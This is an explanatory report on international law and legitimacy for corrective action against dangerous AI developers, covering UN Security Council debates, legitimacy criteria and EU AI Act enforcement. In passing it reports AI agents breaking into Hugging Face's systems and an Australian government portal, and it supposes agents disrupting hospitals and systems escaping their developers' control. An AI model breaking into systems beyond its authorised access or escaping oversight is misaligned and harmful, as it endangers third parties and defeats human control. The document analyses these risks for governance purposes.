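# Who may authorise corrective action against unsafe AI systems when global institutions are deadlocked

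## What is corrective action against unsafe AI, and why is it blocked at the global level?

Corrective action against unsafe artificial intelligence (AI) is any step meant to stop or reduce the danger from an AI system or the company that develops it. It ranges from a letter demanding documents to a military strike. Governments use ordinary law to take the milder steps against companies on their own soil, but acting across borders is harder. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told the United Nations (UN) Security Council in 2025 that a handful of companies in a few countries build the most advanced models, according to the summary in the UN's *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. A company that builds such models is a frontier developer, and the state where the company or its computers are located is the host state.

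The harm need not stay there. In mid-2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a task on their own, running code and using websites) from the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent also entered an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Australia can protest and regulate what OpenAI sells in Australia, but it has no power to halt a training run in California. If the government that has that power declines to use it, someone else must decide whether outsiders may step in. The UN Charter gives that decision to the Security Council when international peace is in danger. The Council has met on AI repeatedly since 2023 but has not come close to making such a decision.

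### Levels, targets and the two roles

Corrective action sorts into five levels, by how deeply each intrudes on a developer or its host state.

1. Demanding information or inspection. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the company stored them.
2. Restricting a model in a market, or withdrawing it. Two days later the Italian authority found DeepSeek's reply insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data.
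3. Cutting off chips, cloud services or finance. The "diffusion framework" of the Biden administration restricted American AI exports and put partner countries such as India in a second tier, until President Trump repealed it, as described in The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.
4. Non-forcible disruption, meaning interference with computers that stops short of force. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of hijacked computers, and then used them to send out software that removed the infection.
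5. Force. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The counterpart today would be a strike on a data centre.

Governments have used each of these instruments, though none of these cases concerned a dangerous frontier model. Italy acted over privacy, and the American export rules served strategic ends.

Corrective action can target the developer, the host state or the AI system itself. A market ban targets the developer, a private company that has to obey the law wherever it does business. Sanctions target the host state, which may have broken no international rule by letting a company train a model on its soil. A system running outside its developer's control is harder to target. Nobody can fine or summon it, and whoever switches it off has to interfere with computers that belong to someone else, perhaps in a country that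 had no part in building it.

Authorising an action is also separate from carrying it out. In 1990 the Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and a coalition under American command did the fighting. The Council was the authorising body, the institution whose decision made the action permissible, but it had no troops of its own. With AI, the two roles could be even further apart, because a cloud company might be the one to shut the system down. An army or a cloud company may be able to stop a system without having the right to do so.

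### The default rule of the Charter

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against one another. Apart from action to which the territorial state consents, the two recognised exceptions are self-defence against an armed attack, under Article 51, and force authorised by the Security Council. The ban covers only the most severe corrective measures. Milder measures fall under other rules, including respect for sovereignty, the prohibition on coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and trade agreements. A government does not need Security Council authorisation to close its own market to a model.

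The Council's coercive powers come from Chapter VII. Under Article 39, it first determines that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, including the interruption of economic relations and means of communication, or military action under Article 42. Article 25 binds every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions. On paper, these powers cover all five levels. The Council imposed weapons inspections on Iraq in 1991, and a cut-off of chips or network connections would clearly fall within Article 41.

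Whether an AI system can be a "threat to the peace" is less settled. The Center on International Cooperation at New York University argues in *Aware but Unwired* (2026) that the founders designed the Council for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, while AI involves private companies, systems that outsiders can hardly observe, and disputed responsibility. It lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the questions the Council has left underdeveloped. But the Council has interpreted the term broadly before. In 2004 it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups, and in 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although it did not involve an attack. According to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, a European diplomat who spoke anonymously before the Council's September 2026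 meeting thought the loss of control over AI fell squarely within the mandate, and worried most about a war set off by algorithms interacting with each other. The diplomat is probably right about the mandate, given these precedents. Article 39 leaves the determination to the Council's own judgment, so the obstacle is getting the Council to vote for it.

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires substantive decisions to have nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision. Procedural decisions, such as whether to hold a meeting, also need nine votes, but no member can veto them, so the Council can discuss AI even if a permanent member objects.

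A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI of the UN Charter, but not when it votes on coercive measures under Chapter VII. A permanent member may therefore veto such measures against itself or a company it hosts. This matters more for AI than for most subjects because the United States and China, which The Indian Express calls the two leading powers in AI development, are both permanent members.

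### From the first meeting to the American reversal

Britain brought AI to the UN Security Council in July 2023, when Foreign Secretary James Cleverly opened what he described as the Council's first discussion of the subject (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). At that meeting, China likened AI without controls to a "runaway horse", while the American delegation objected to governments using it for censorship and repression. The United States convened the second formal meeting in December 2024. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) also lists informal Arria-formula meetings, where members hear outside speakers and take no decisions.

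At the December 2024 meeting, the United States was still on the other side of the argument. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting, and Britain's deputy ambassador thanked Washington for its leadership in AI governance, including the first General Assembly resolution on AI (Kariuki, *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). The resistance to common rules came from Russia, which warned against norms imposed by the West (United Nations, *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*).

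In September 2025, South Korea held the Council presidency and convened an open debate, at which the American delegate "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. According to the United Nations summary, he called concern with "so-called 'existential risks'" a danger to progress. China urged a consensus on global governance. David Lammy, for Britain, said that superintelligence was on the horizon (Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*) and recommended resilience, which means preparing for harm more than preventing it. The American refusal is the policy of one administration, held steadily since 2025. The Charter does not require it, and a later government could drop it.

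### 23 September 2026: what the briefers and governments asked for

France held the UN Security Council presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting for the 23rd, chaired by Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot. According to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The briefers were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the scientific panel on AI that the General Assembly set up in 2025.

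*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* contains the longest list of demands. Bengio said that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm, and that developers should have to show independent experts first that a system is safe to train and then that it is safe to deploy. He called for frontier AI to be licensed, as medicine, aviation and nuclear energy already are, and for compulsory liability insurance, a shared definition of an AI incident and a common reporting mechanism. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition leaves them no choice. He said they could slow down, but that the world should not count on them to do so.

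Amodei's requests were narrower. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that he sought agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious safety incidents. Altman asked for standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. He wanted governments answerable to their own people to shape these standards through democratic processes. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he feared a loss of control over AI and its use by one person, company or country to impose its will on the rest. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he also said rival countries had cooperated over powerful new technologies before. Delangue, whose company the OpenAI agents had attacked,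 asked for more transparency across the industry and argued that the danger lay in unequal access. His staff had used a Chinese model to fight off the agents because comparable American models had tighter restrictions.

These are requests for rules. Neither Bengio's text nor the press accounts of the other three include a request for the Council to determine that a threat to the peace exists, or to order a developer or host state to do anything. Amodei came closest, arguing that the dangers were serious enough to concern the Council and not just ministries of economy or communications.

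Among the permanent members, France and Britain broadly sided with the briefers. Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for an international framework to regulate AI, to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that governments could not leave the prevention of catastrophe to technology companies, and that the companies' own leaders were saying so. He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency the following year, but the G20, a forum of large economies, lacks the Security Council's binding powers.

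China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, and for equal weight on development and security. This sounds close to the European position, but according to Asharq Al-Awsat, Fu also warned against narrow technology blocs that force other countries to take sides and allow what he called digital hegemony. China thus supports global governance but objects to governance by a Western bloc, and any coalition that excludes China should expect that objection.

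### Why the United States refuses

The dispute had begun the day before in the General Assembly. Secretary-General António Guterres called for additional safeguards and for conditions that would allow the "responsible pacing" of AI. Less than an hour later, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, which he had decided to call superintelligence (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, repeated the refusal to the Security Council on 23 September, saying Washington would accept no "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence".

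His main reason was that each government should make law for its own people. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," he said. Kratsios held that sovereign nations, responsible companies and free people, rather than a global regulator, would secure a prosperous future. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* lists the steps he said Washington had already taken: work with frontier developers on testing new models, clearinghouses for coordinating repairs to software vulnerabilities, and guidance on which existing law enforcement tools apply to harmful uses.

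His second argument was that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand." He said international bodies should share good practice so that countries can build expertise at home. Both arguments had a strategic motive behind them, which Trump stated more openly than his adviser did. Trump told the Assembly that the United States leads China and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

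The competence argument is partly right about the Council as it now works. The Center on International Cooperation puts the lack of structured access to technical expertise first among the Council's gaps. But the Council could hire experts or borrow them from the UN system's existing scientific panel.

The argument from elected legislatures is harder to assess. It explains why Americans might refuse rules from a body they did not elect, but it does not help Australians when an American AI agent enters their government's server, because Australians do not vote for Congress. It also assumes that the national legislature will legislate, and Trump has argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation. Critics of the speech could also cite Kratsios's concession that each country's representatives should regulate for their own people. By that principle, a country may demand test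 results from an American developer or bar its model from the local market, though Washington might still object.

Kratsios still accepted international dialogue so long as it did not "drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. In the same week, American and Chinese officials were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. The United States was willing to exchange information with its main rival but would not accept an international authority over its developers.

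### 24 November 2026: a wider debate and a narrower subject

Latvia called the next meeting, an open debate on 24 November chaired by its president, Edgars Rinkēvičs. The theme was conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change, covering topics from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping and recovery after war, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). Speakers included Guterres, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, a research director of the International Peace Institute, a vice-president of Microsoft and representatives of 85 states, according to VietnamPlus' *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026). Much of the debate was about AI on the battlefield, and frontier developers received less attention than in September.

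UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed that states agree on common baselines for frontier AI systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. States should then work towards a multilateral framework for AI risk management, "backed by credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He said AI companies must also be held accountable, as the makers of aircraft and medicines have been. He told the Council that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities bear the greatest responsibility, and repeated his call for negotiations on a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. The Iranian outlet Javan Online's *دبیرکل سازمان ملل متحد درباره خطرات هوش مصنوعی بدون نظارت هشدار داد* (2026) reported that he also asked for direct communication channels between states to prevent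 miscalculation.

Guterres's plan starts with measurement and leaves enforcement for later. The oversight he describes would reveal that a developer had breached a limit, but he did not name a body that would then stop the developer.

Russia, India and Vietnam asked for less, and all three could be satisfied without a new authority over anyone. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the existing foundations, from the Charter to the responsibility of states, remained as relevant as ever (TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*). India wanted the use of AI in conflicts to keep humans at the centre, respect sovereignty and follow international law, and it warned that terrorists could misuse AI (ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts*, 2026). Vietnam asked for meaningful human oversight, risk assessment and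 accountability.

### What exactly is in deadlock

The United States has not, in the strict sense, vetoed global action on AI. A veto is a permanent member's vote against a draft resolution that would otherwise pass, and the published accounts of the Security Council's AI meetings between July 2023 and November 2026 mention no draft on frontier AI, no vote and no veto. The Center on International Cooperation's September 2026 summary of the Council's activity lists debates, statements and warnings from outside speakers, plus an informal dialogue on 2 September about practical uses of AI in preventing conflict. The Council votes on resolutions in public, and a vote on a binding AI resolution would be hard to miss, so very likely none has taken place. However, members circulate drafts privately first, so one could have been dropped at that stage without any public record.

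The Security Council's five permanent members lack the consensus to build anything lasting on AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation, they do not agree enough to create a subsidiary body on AI, or even a dedicated agenda item. The Center therefore recommends working with existing tools: regular briefings, attention to AI in the Council's files on particular countries, more use of expert monitors, and a clearer view of when AI meets the test of Article 39. There is also deadlock over any global authority to set binding rules for frontier developers. The United States explicitly refuses to accept one, whether in the Security Council or in any other international forum.

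Enforcement action against a particular developer or host state is different because nobody has proposed any, so the claim that the Security Council would fail to agree is a prediction. It is likely to be right for a developer in the United States or China, since the host state could veto the measure. It is much less certain for a reckless company in a small country that no permanent member wants to protect. It is also not obvious that any of the five permanent members would protect a system that had escaped everyone's control and was attacking all of them. The Council might be able to act in those cases, as it did when it repeatedly sanctioned North Korea over its nuclear tests.

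Since 2022, a veto in the Security Council has required the General Assembly to meet within ten working days to debate the matter, and the state that cast the veto can expect to explain itself there. No such meeting is required if no one tables a draft. Any Council member could table one, even a modest text on incident reporting, to find out whether nine members would support it and whether the United States would vote against it in public, but none appears to have done so.

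## What makes a body's authorisation legitimate?

Suppose the Security Council never votes on a dangerous AI system, and a dozen governments decide without the Council that a foreign developer must halt a training run. People could object that the decision was unlawful, that these governments had no right to make it, or that nobody else will respect it. Any one of these objections can be valid even if the other two are not.

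A permanent member of the UN Security Council acts lawfully when it vetoes action against a government that is killing its own citizens, but few people would defend its moral right to do so. NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo is the usual example of the reverse. The Council had not authorised it, and many people who thought it unlawful still thought it justified. People may also accept a body's orders when it has no right to give them. A cloud company in Singapore may obey an American order because it fears losing American customers, and its obedience is not evidence that the United States was entitled to give the order.

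### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) proposes a standard for judging whether bodies such as the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the Security Council are legitimate in the normative sense, meaning that they have the right to rule. The paper distinguishes this from sociological legitimacy, which an institution has if people widely believe it has that right.

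On one definition, an institution has the right to rule if it is justified in making rules and penalising disobedience, and if those it addresses have a reason to comply whether or not they like a particular rule. Club members who agreed to the club's rules, for example, have a reason to follow even the ones they find silly. The second condition is demanding for AI, because a host state should give weight to an order to halt a system even when its own experts think the system is safe. If governments gave weight only to orders they already agreed with, the authorising body would be merely advisory.

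Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution can be legitimate without being fully just. Governments disagree about what global justice requires, and refusing to support any institution that falls short of it would leave nobody able to make the world more just. But Buchanan and Keohane also think legitimacy requires more than mutual advantage, because interests change and support based on them can disappear. They propose three substantive criteria, along with conditions that let outsiders check whether an institution meets them.

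Minimal moral acceptability means that the institution does not persist in serious injustice, above all violations of the least controversial human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. An AI authority would fail this standard if it kept ordering shutdowns that cut hospitals off from systems their patients depended on, whatever harm it prevented elsewhere.

Comparative benefit means that the institution provides something people could not otherwise get. Its legitimacy comes into question if an alternative would do significantly better, provided that alternative is feasible, morally acceptable, and reachable without excessive expense or disruption. A perfect world AI agency that no major power will join therefore does not call into question the legitimacy of an imperfect body that exists.

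Institutional integrity means no egregious gap between what an institution does and the procedures and goals it claims to follow. Buchanan and Keohane cite as a failure the UN's Oil-for-Food Program of the 1990s, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates, and UN overseers broke their own rules on accountability. Buchanan and Keohane also apply the criterion to an institution's design. If the Security Council's voting rules make it incapable of stopping mass violations of human rights, which it acknowledges as one of its chief goals, that counts against its legitimacy. The same criticism cannot yet be made over AI, because the Council has not professed a comparable goal there.

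Buchanan and Keohane put so much weight on transparency and accountability because outsiders can rarely see whether an institution meets these criteria. Accountability requires standards that officials must meet, information that lets others check whether they do, and a way for those others to penalise failure. It also has to be owed to the right people. The World Bank, they note, was highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. They therefore want outsiders such as campaign groups, journalists and independent experts, and not just a fixed set of overseers, to be able to get the information, demand public reasons for controversial decisions, and contest who the institution answers to. If an institution persistently refuses, they presume it is illegitimate, much as a buyer assumes the worst of a used car when the seller won't let a mechanic look at it.

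Openness is harder with AI because evidence that a model can break into banking software, or help someone design a pathogen, may be dangerous to publish, and developers treat test results as trade secrets. On Buchanan and Keohane's account, the presumption in favour of transparency is strong but rebuttable, so a body could show the evidence to independent experts from several countries and publish it once the danger has passed. If it shows the evidence to nobody outside its own membership, everyone else has to take its word for the danger.

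### Legitimate compared with what?

Buchanan and Keohane call their criteria "counting principles", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. An institution that fails one or two may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if having no institution would be bad enough, and if there is reason to think it has the resources and political will to correct the fault. The kind of benefit it provides also matters. An institution's lack of integrity might be excused if it protects basic human rights, but making trade slightly freer could not excuse human rights abuses.

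This comparison matters a great deal when the global institution is deadlocked. A regional body or a coalition has to do better than whatever would otherwise happen, which may be nothing. It does not have to be as representative as the General Assembly or have the Council's legal powers. But the argument is easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to act alone can claim that nobody else will. The requirement that a body be willing to correct faults offers some protection, since a coalition that obstructs a broader body undermines its own claim that there is no alternative.

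Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to an institution simply because it has the resources and no one else is doing the job. A cloud company may be the only party able to shut a system down within the hour, but showing that it has a duty to do so takes a further argument.

The standard has a weakness here because it was designed for permanent institutions. Words like "persist" and "pattern" apply only to a body with a record. A coalition that governments put together in a week has none, so nobody can say whether it keeps to its own procedures. The standard therefore favours existing bodies, which gives governments that expect to act together on AI a reason to agree on procedures in advance and test them on small cases.

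### Consent and a say for those affected

Many international lawyers would find this standard too loose. On what Buchanan and Keohane call the "Pedigree View", an institution is legitimate if and only if states created it by consent, through the recognised procedures of international law. The Security Council meets this test because UN members ratified the Charter, including the veto. A coalition has authority only over its own members. The view is practical because consent is usually on record, whereas governments can argue endlessly about comparative benefit. Requiring a state's agreement before binding it also gives weak states some protection against strong ones.

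The two authors reject state consent as the standard for legitimacy because many governments do not represent their people, and an illegitimate government cannot confer legitimacy on an institution. Requiring every state's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. The authors doubt that the requirement protects the weak, who have more to fear from powerful states acting outside institutions than from those states dominating the institutions.

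Consent by democracies is harder to dismiss. Buchanan and Keohane keep a strong presumption that a global institution is illegitimate unless rights-respecting democracies continue to consent to it. Michael Kratsios's argument to the Council from elected legislatures is a version of this view. But the presumption does not give each democracy a veto. If a democracy is waging an unjust war, its opposition does not discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars. Buchanan and Keohane think that critics who appeal to the will of the people assume, without argument, that the popular will need not take account of outsiders. A democracy that shelters a developer endangering other countries is in a similar position if the danger is real. While experts still seriously dispute the danger, a large democracy's refusal should count heavily.

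Another tradition holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. This principle is appealing for AI, which a few companies build and everyone has to live with. Taken literally, though, it is too broad. A sufficiently dangerous AI system affects the whole world, so only something close to a world democracy could authorise action against it. Buchanan and Keohane think the political conditions for that do not exist and will not in the foreseeable future, and their own standard does not require that all those affected take part. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also resists the step from affected interests to global democracy, because he thinks countries are not yet so interdependent that their citizens can treat one another justly only under a common legal order. He argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy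 because of what they achieve, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of fair agreement. His premise about interdependence describes the world in 2016, and it would be weaker, at least for AI, if AI systems came to threaten people everywhere.

People can also have a say without having a vote. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), no single global design can be recognised everywhere, but some principles can apply across legal systems, including accessible ways to challenge decisions, impartial review and effective redress. Governments could offer these to people outside their borders without a world parliament. Those entitled to them would include people harmed by the corrective action itself, such as the owners of a Kenyan business that loses the AI service it depends on because a coalition ordered the service shut down.

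### A rich coalition that gets it right

Imagine that ten wealthy democracies control most of the supply of advanced chips and cloud services. A developer in a country outside the group releases AI agents that start disrupting payments and hospital records in a dozen poor countries, and the developer's government does nothing. The ten democracies order their companies to cut the developer off and have technicians disable the agents on servers in that country. The attacks stop. Almost all the people who benefit are foreigners whom the ten neither represented nor consulted.

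On the consent view, each of the ten states may tell its own companies what not to sell, subject to its trade agreements. But that view gives them no authority to disable software on the host state's territory, even if the operation succeeds, because the host never agreed to it.

Someone who believes that those affected should have a say would object even to the export cut-off, because the ten decided what risks a dozen other countries should run. They might have decided differently had the agents been attacking a competitor. For people who could not influence the decision, the good outcome was luck. A coalition that claims to act for humanity is also open to a criticism made in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on Matthijs Maas's book about global AI governance. The essay argues that his appeals to what "we" should do about AI obscure the differences among states,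 international institutions and technology companies.

By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the coalition has a fair but incomplete claim to legitimacy. It violated no basic rights and provided a benefit nobody else was providing. Its weakness is that it answers to its own voters, and Buchanan and Keohane concede that accountability to rich democracies can work against the world's worst-off people. The ten members would strengthen their claim by publishing their evidence, allowing outsiders to investigate and giving the dozen countries a formal role next time. The claim would lapse if a broader body became able to do the same work.

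Buchanan and Keohane's verdict seems the most defensible of the three. Under a rule that condemns the rescue outright, the patients in those hospitals would suffer for a defect in international institutions that they did not cause. But the affected-interests objection still applies to the ten's failure to consult. Telephoning a dozen governments takes a day or two, and a coalition that had that much time has no good excuse for not calling them.

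### The 2001 criteria for intervention

Diplomats faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the Security Council failed to stop the genocide in Rwanda. In September 2000 Canada set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty to say when outsiders may intervene in a country. *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the commission's report, argued that a state's sovereignty carries a duty to protect its people, and that if the state is unwilling or unable to protect them, the duty passes to other states. The report set six criteria for military intervention.

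1. Just cause: large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either under way or imminently likely.
2. Right intention: the main purpose is to halt or avert human suffering, whatever other motives the interveners have.
3. Last resort: there are reasonable grounds for believing that milder measures would fail, though nobody has to have tried them all.
4. Proportional means: the scale, duration and intensity are the minimum needed to protect people.
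5. Reasonable prospects: the action has a fair chance of working and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.
6. Right authority: a proper body has approved the action.

The Commission put the Security Council first as the right authority and wanted would-be interveners to formally request its authorisation in every case. If the Council refused or took too long, they could turn to the General Assembly in an emergency session, or to a regional organisation acting within its own area and seeking the Council's approval afterwards. The Commission ranked coalitions and single states last and did not endorse them, because it thought no consensus would ever form around interventions that neither the Council nor the Assembly had approved. However, it warned that if the Council failed to act during a massacre, states would act without its approval, possibly for worse reasons and with less restraint.

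The Commission also asked the permanent members not to use their vetoes in humanitarian emergencies, except where their vital interests were at stake. That exception would defeat the request in AI cases, since a government that sees AI as the key to national power will call its leading developer a vital interest. The Commission observed that permanent members that insist on keeping the veto have a weaker case for going around the Council when another member uses one, which is awkward for Britain and France.

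Governments adopted a much narrower version at the 2005 World Summit. The text, reproduced in the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, covers genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In it, states say they are ready to act "through the Security Council", case by case, when peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their populations. The text omits the criteria for force, the restraint on the veto and the fallback authorities. The United Nations calls this a political commitment based on states' existing legal obligations.

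The narrowing matters for AI because a host state that ignored a lethal AI system could fall under the 2001 criteria, which cover deaths that result from a state's neglect and even natural or environmental catastrophes that a state will not or cannot deal with. Under the 2005 text, the state would have to be failing to prevent one of the four crimes. In 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon cautioned against extending the principle to disease, climate change or natural disasters, for fear of losing the agreement altogether. Governments still invoke the principle within those limits. *R2P References in United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (2025), a list kept by the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, includes a resolution of 22 December 2025 recalling North Korea's responsibility to protect its population from crimes against humanity.

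A more basic mismatch is that the responsibility to protect concerns people inside the state where the intervention takes place, whereas an AI system may endanger people anywhere. The Commission said it had not written its framework for states facing attacks on their own nationals, although it thought right intention, last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects also applied to military action against terrorists. Using these criteria for AI would likewise extend them beyond their original purpose.

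### When the harm has not happened yet

The criteria assume a catastrophe that observers can see or foresee. The danger from frontier AI may instead be a probability that experts dispute, and some of the criteria work better than others in that case.

The criterion of right intention can be applied to AI fairly easily. The Commission accepted mixed motives and suggested treating collective action and support from the region and the people at risk as signs of right intention. These signs would be especially useful for AI, because governments that host competing developers stand to profit from shutting down a rival. The criterion of last resort also applies, since it already depends on predicting whether milder measures would work.

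The just cause criterion is hard to apply to unsafe AI systems. The Commission allowed anticipatory action on "clear evidence of likely large scale killing", so that nobody would have to wait for a genocide to begin. Such evidence existed in Rwanda, because officials connected to the government were planning the killing and some people at the UN knew it. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, or might escape its developer's control, there would be no such planner to discover, and the evidence would be test results and expert judgment about something without precedent. Even for atrocities, the Commission could not identify a universally respected, impartial source outside government that would put the facts beyond dispute. The obvious candidate, the International Committee of the Red Cross, refused the role.

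Imminence is an even worse guide, because the last good chance to act may come months before any harm is imminent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them, so no one can recall them. For AI, a better test is whether waiting would rule out the milder options.

The criterion of proportional means fits only in part. The rule of using the least that will work applies equally well to possible and actual harms. But the Commission also wanted the response to match the size of the provocation, and it is unclear how to measure the size of a risk. The obvious method, multiplying the harm by its probability, gives strange results. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths comes to 10,000 expected deaths. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive comes to 80,000, so it would justify harsher measures,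 although nobody can reliably tell a one-in-100,000 chance from one in ten million. Anyone could therefore loosen the limit by imagining a bigger disaster. It would be safer to let the quality of the evidence cap the severity of the measure, however large the feared harm.

The criterion of reasonable prospects applies well to AI and rules out a great deal. Bombing a data centre achieves little if copies of the model are running elsewhere. The Commission also concluded that the criterion would probably preclude military action against any permanent member of the Council, or any other major power, because of the war that would follow. This rules out force against the United States and China, even for someone who accepts every other argument for it. The Commission still allowed sanctions and other pressure against major powers, and it set a lower threshold of cause for political, economic and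 judicial measures than for military action. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came nowhere near large-scale loss of life, but under that lower threshold it could justify a demand for information or a restriction on the market.

### A working test

These arguments reduce to three groups of questions, which apply to any body that claims to authorise a corrective action.

1. Legitimacy. Would this body's decision protect people better than any feasible alternative, including waiting, and without violating basic rights? Is its evidence strong enough for a measure this severe? Does it give its reasons in public, and can the people whom the danger or the measure would hurt challenge them and obtain redress? Do most rights-respecting democracies accept its role? A body need not do well on every count, but the worse it does, the better its results have to be.
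2. Mandate. Which legal text gives the body power over this subject, in this territory, by this measure? A strong moral case does not fill a gap in the law, though it may be a reason to change it.
3. Capacity. Can the body, or someone acting for it, establish that the danger exists, reach the developer or the machines, and act in time? Will the companies and governments whose help it needs actually cooperate? Whether others accept the decision counts here, as one of the means of carrying it out.

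The answers apply only to a particular measure against a particular target. The same body may meet all three criteria for demanding documents from a developer but none of them for bombing a data centre.

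## What can the European Union and national regulators order by themselves?

A government needs no international authorisation to close its own market to an AI model, because sovereignty gives it power over its own territory. Trade agreements set some limits. A state that has opened its market to foreign digital services usually may not ban a foreign model while allowing the sale of an equally dangerous domestic one. The European Union (EU) has this power over AI models because its 27 member states gave it the authority to make law for their common market.

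### Companies abroad, effects at home

In international law, writing a rule and enforcing it are separate powers. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but it left states wide freedom to apply their laws to what people do abroad. The EU may therefore write rules for a company in San Francisco, but European officials cannot enter its offices and shut down a server without US permission.

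Competition regulators have used this freedom the most. In 1945 an American appeals court applied American antitrust law to a cartel of foreign aluminium producers, because the cartel had intended to affect imports into the United States and had done so. Lawyers call this the effects doctrine. European governments resented it for decades, and Britain passed a law in 1980 to obstruct it. But in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted, in a case about the chipmaker Intel, that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad if it has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. The legal basis for the doctrine is weaker outside competition law.

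The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, relies on a narrower link. Its rules for models apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established, according to the European Commission's guidance. A developer in Shenzhen or San Francisco therefore comes under the Act by offering its model in the EU, whether for money or free of charge. The legislators chose not to extend the Act to foreign training runs merely because they were likely to cause damage in Europe, and that choice led to the main legal dispute over the incidents of 2026.

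### The procedure, from alert to fine

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are built into many products. Developers of the most capable ones, those with "systemic risk", must also address dangers such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate others.

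The European Commission, the EU's executive, has sole authority to enforce the rules for AI models, which it does through its AI Office (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). National authorities police most of the products that companies build on the models. They were slow to get ready, and by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 member states.

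The procedure for models has six steps. The Commission may skip the first and need not take the others in strict order.

1. Alert. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for a scientific panel. Under *Article 90*, the panel may alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. At least a simple majority of the members must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). They have to set out facts and reasons, but they do not have to prove the danger.
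2. Information. The Commission may demand a developer's documents, and any further information it needs to check compliance, under *Article 91*. It needs no suspicion of wrongdoing. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.
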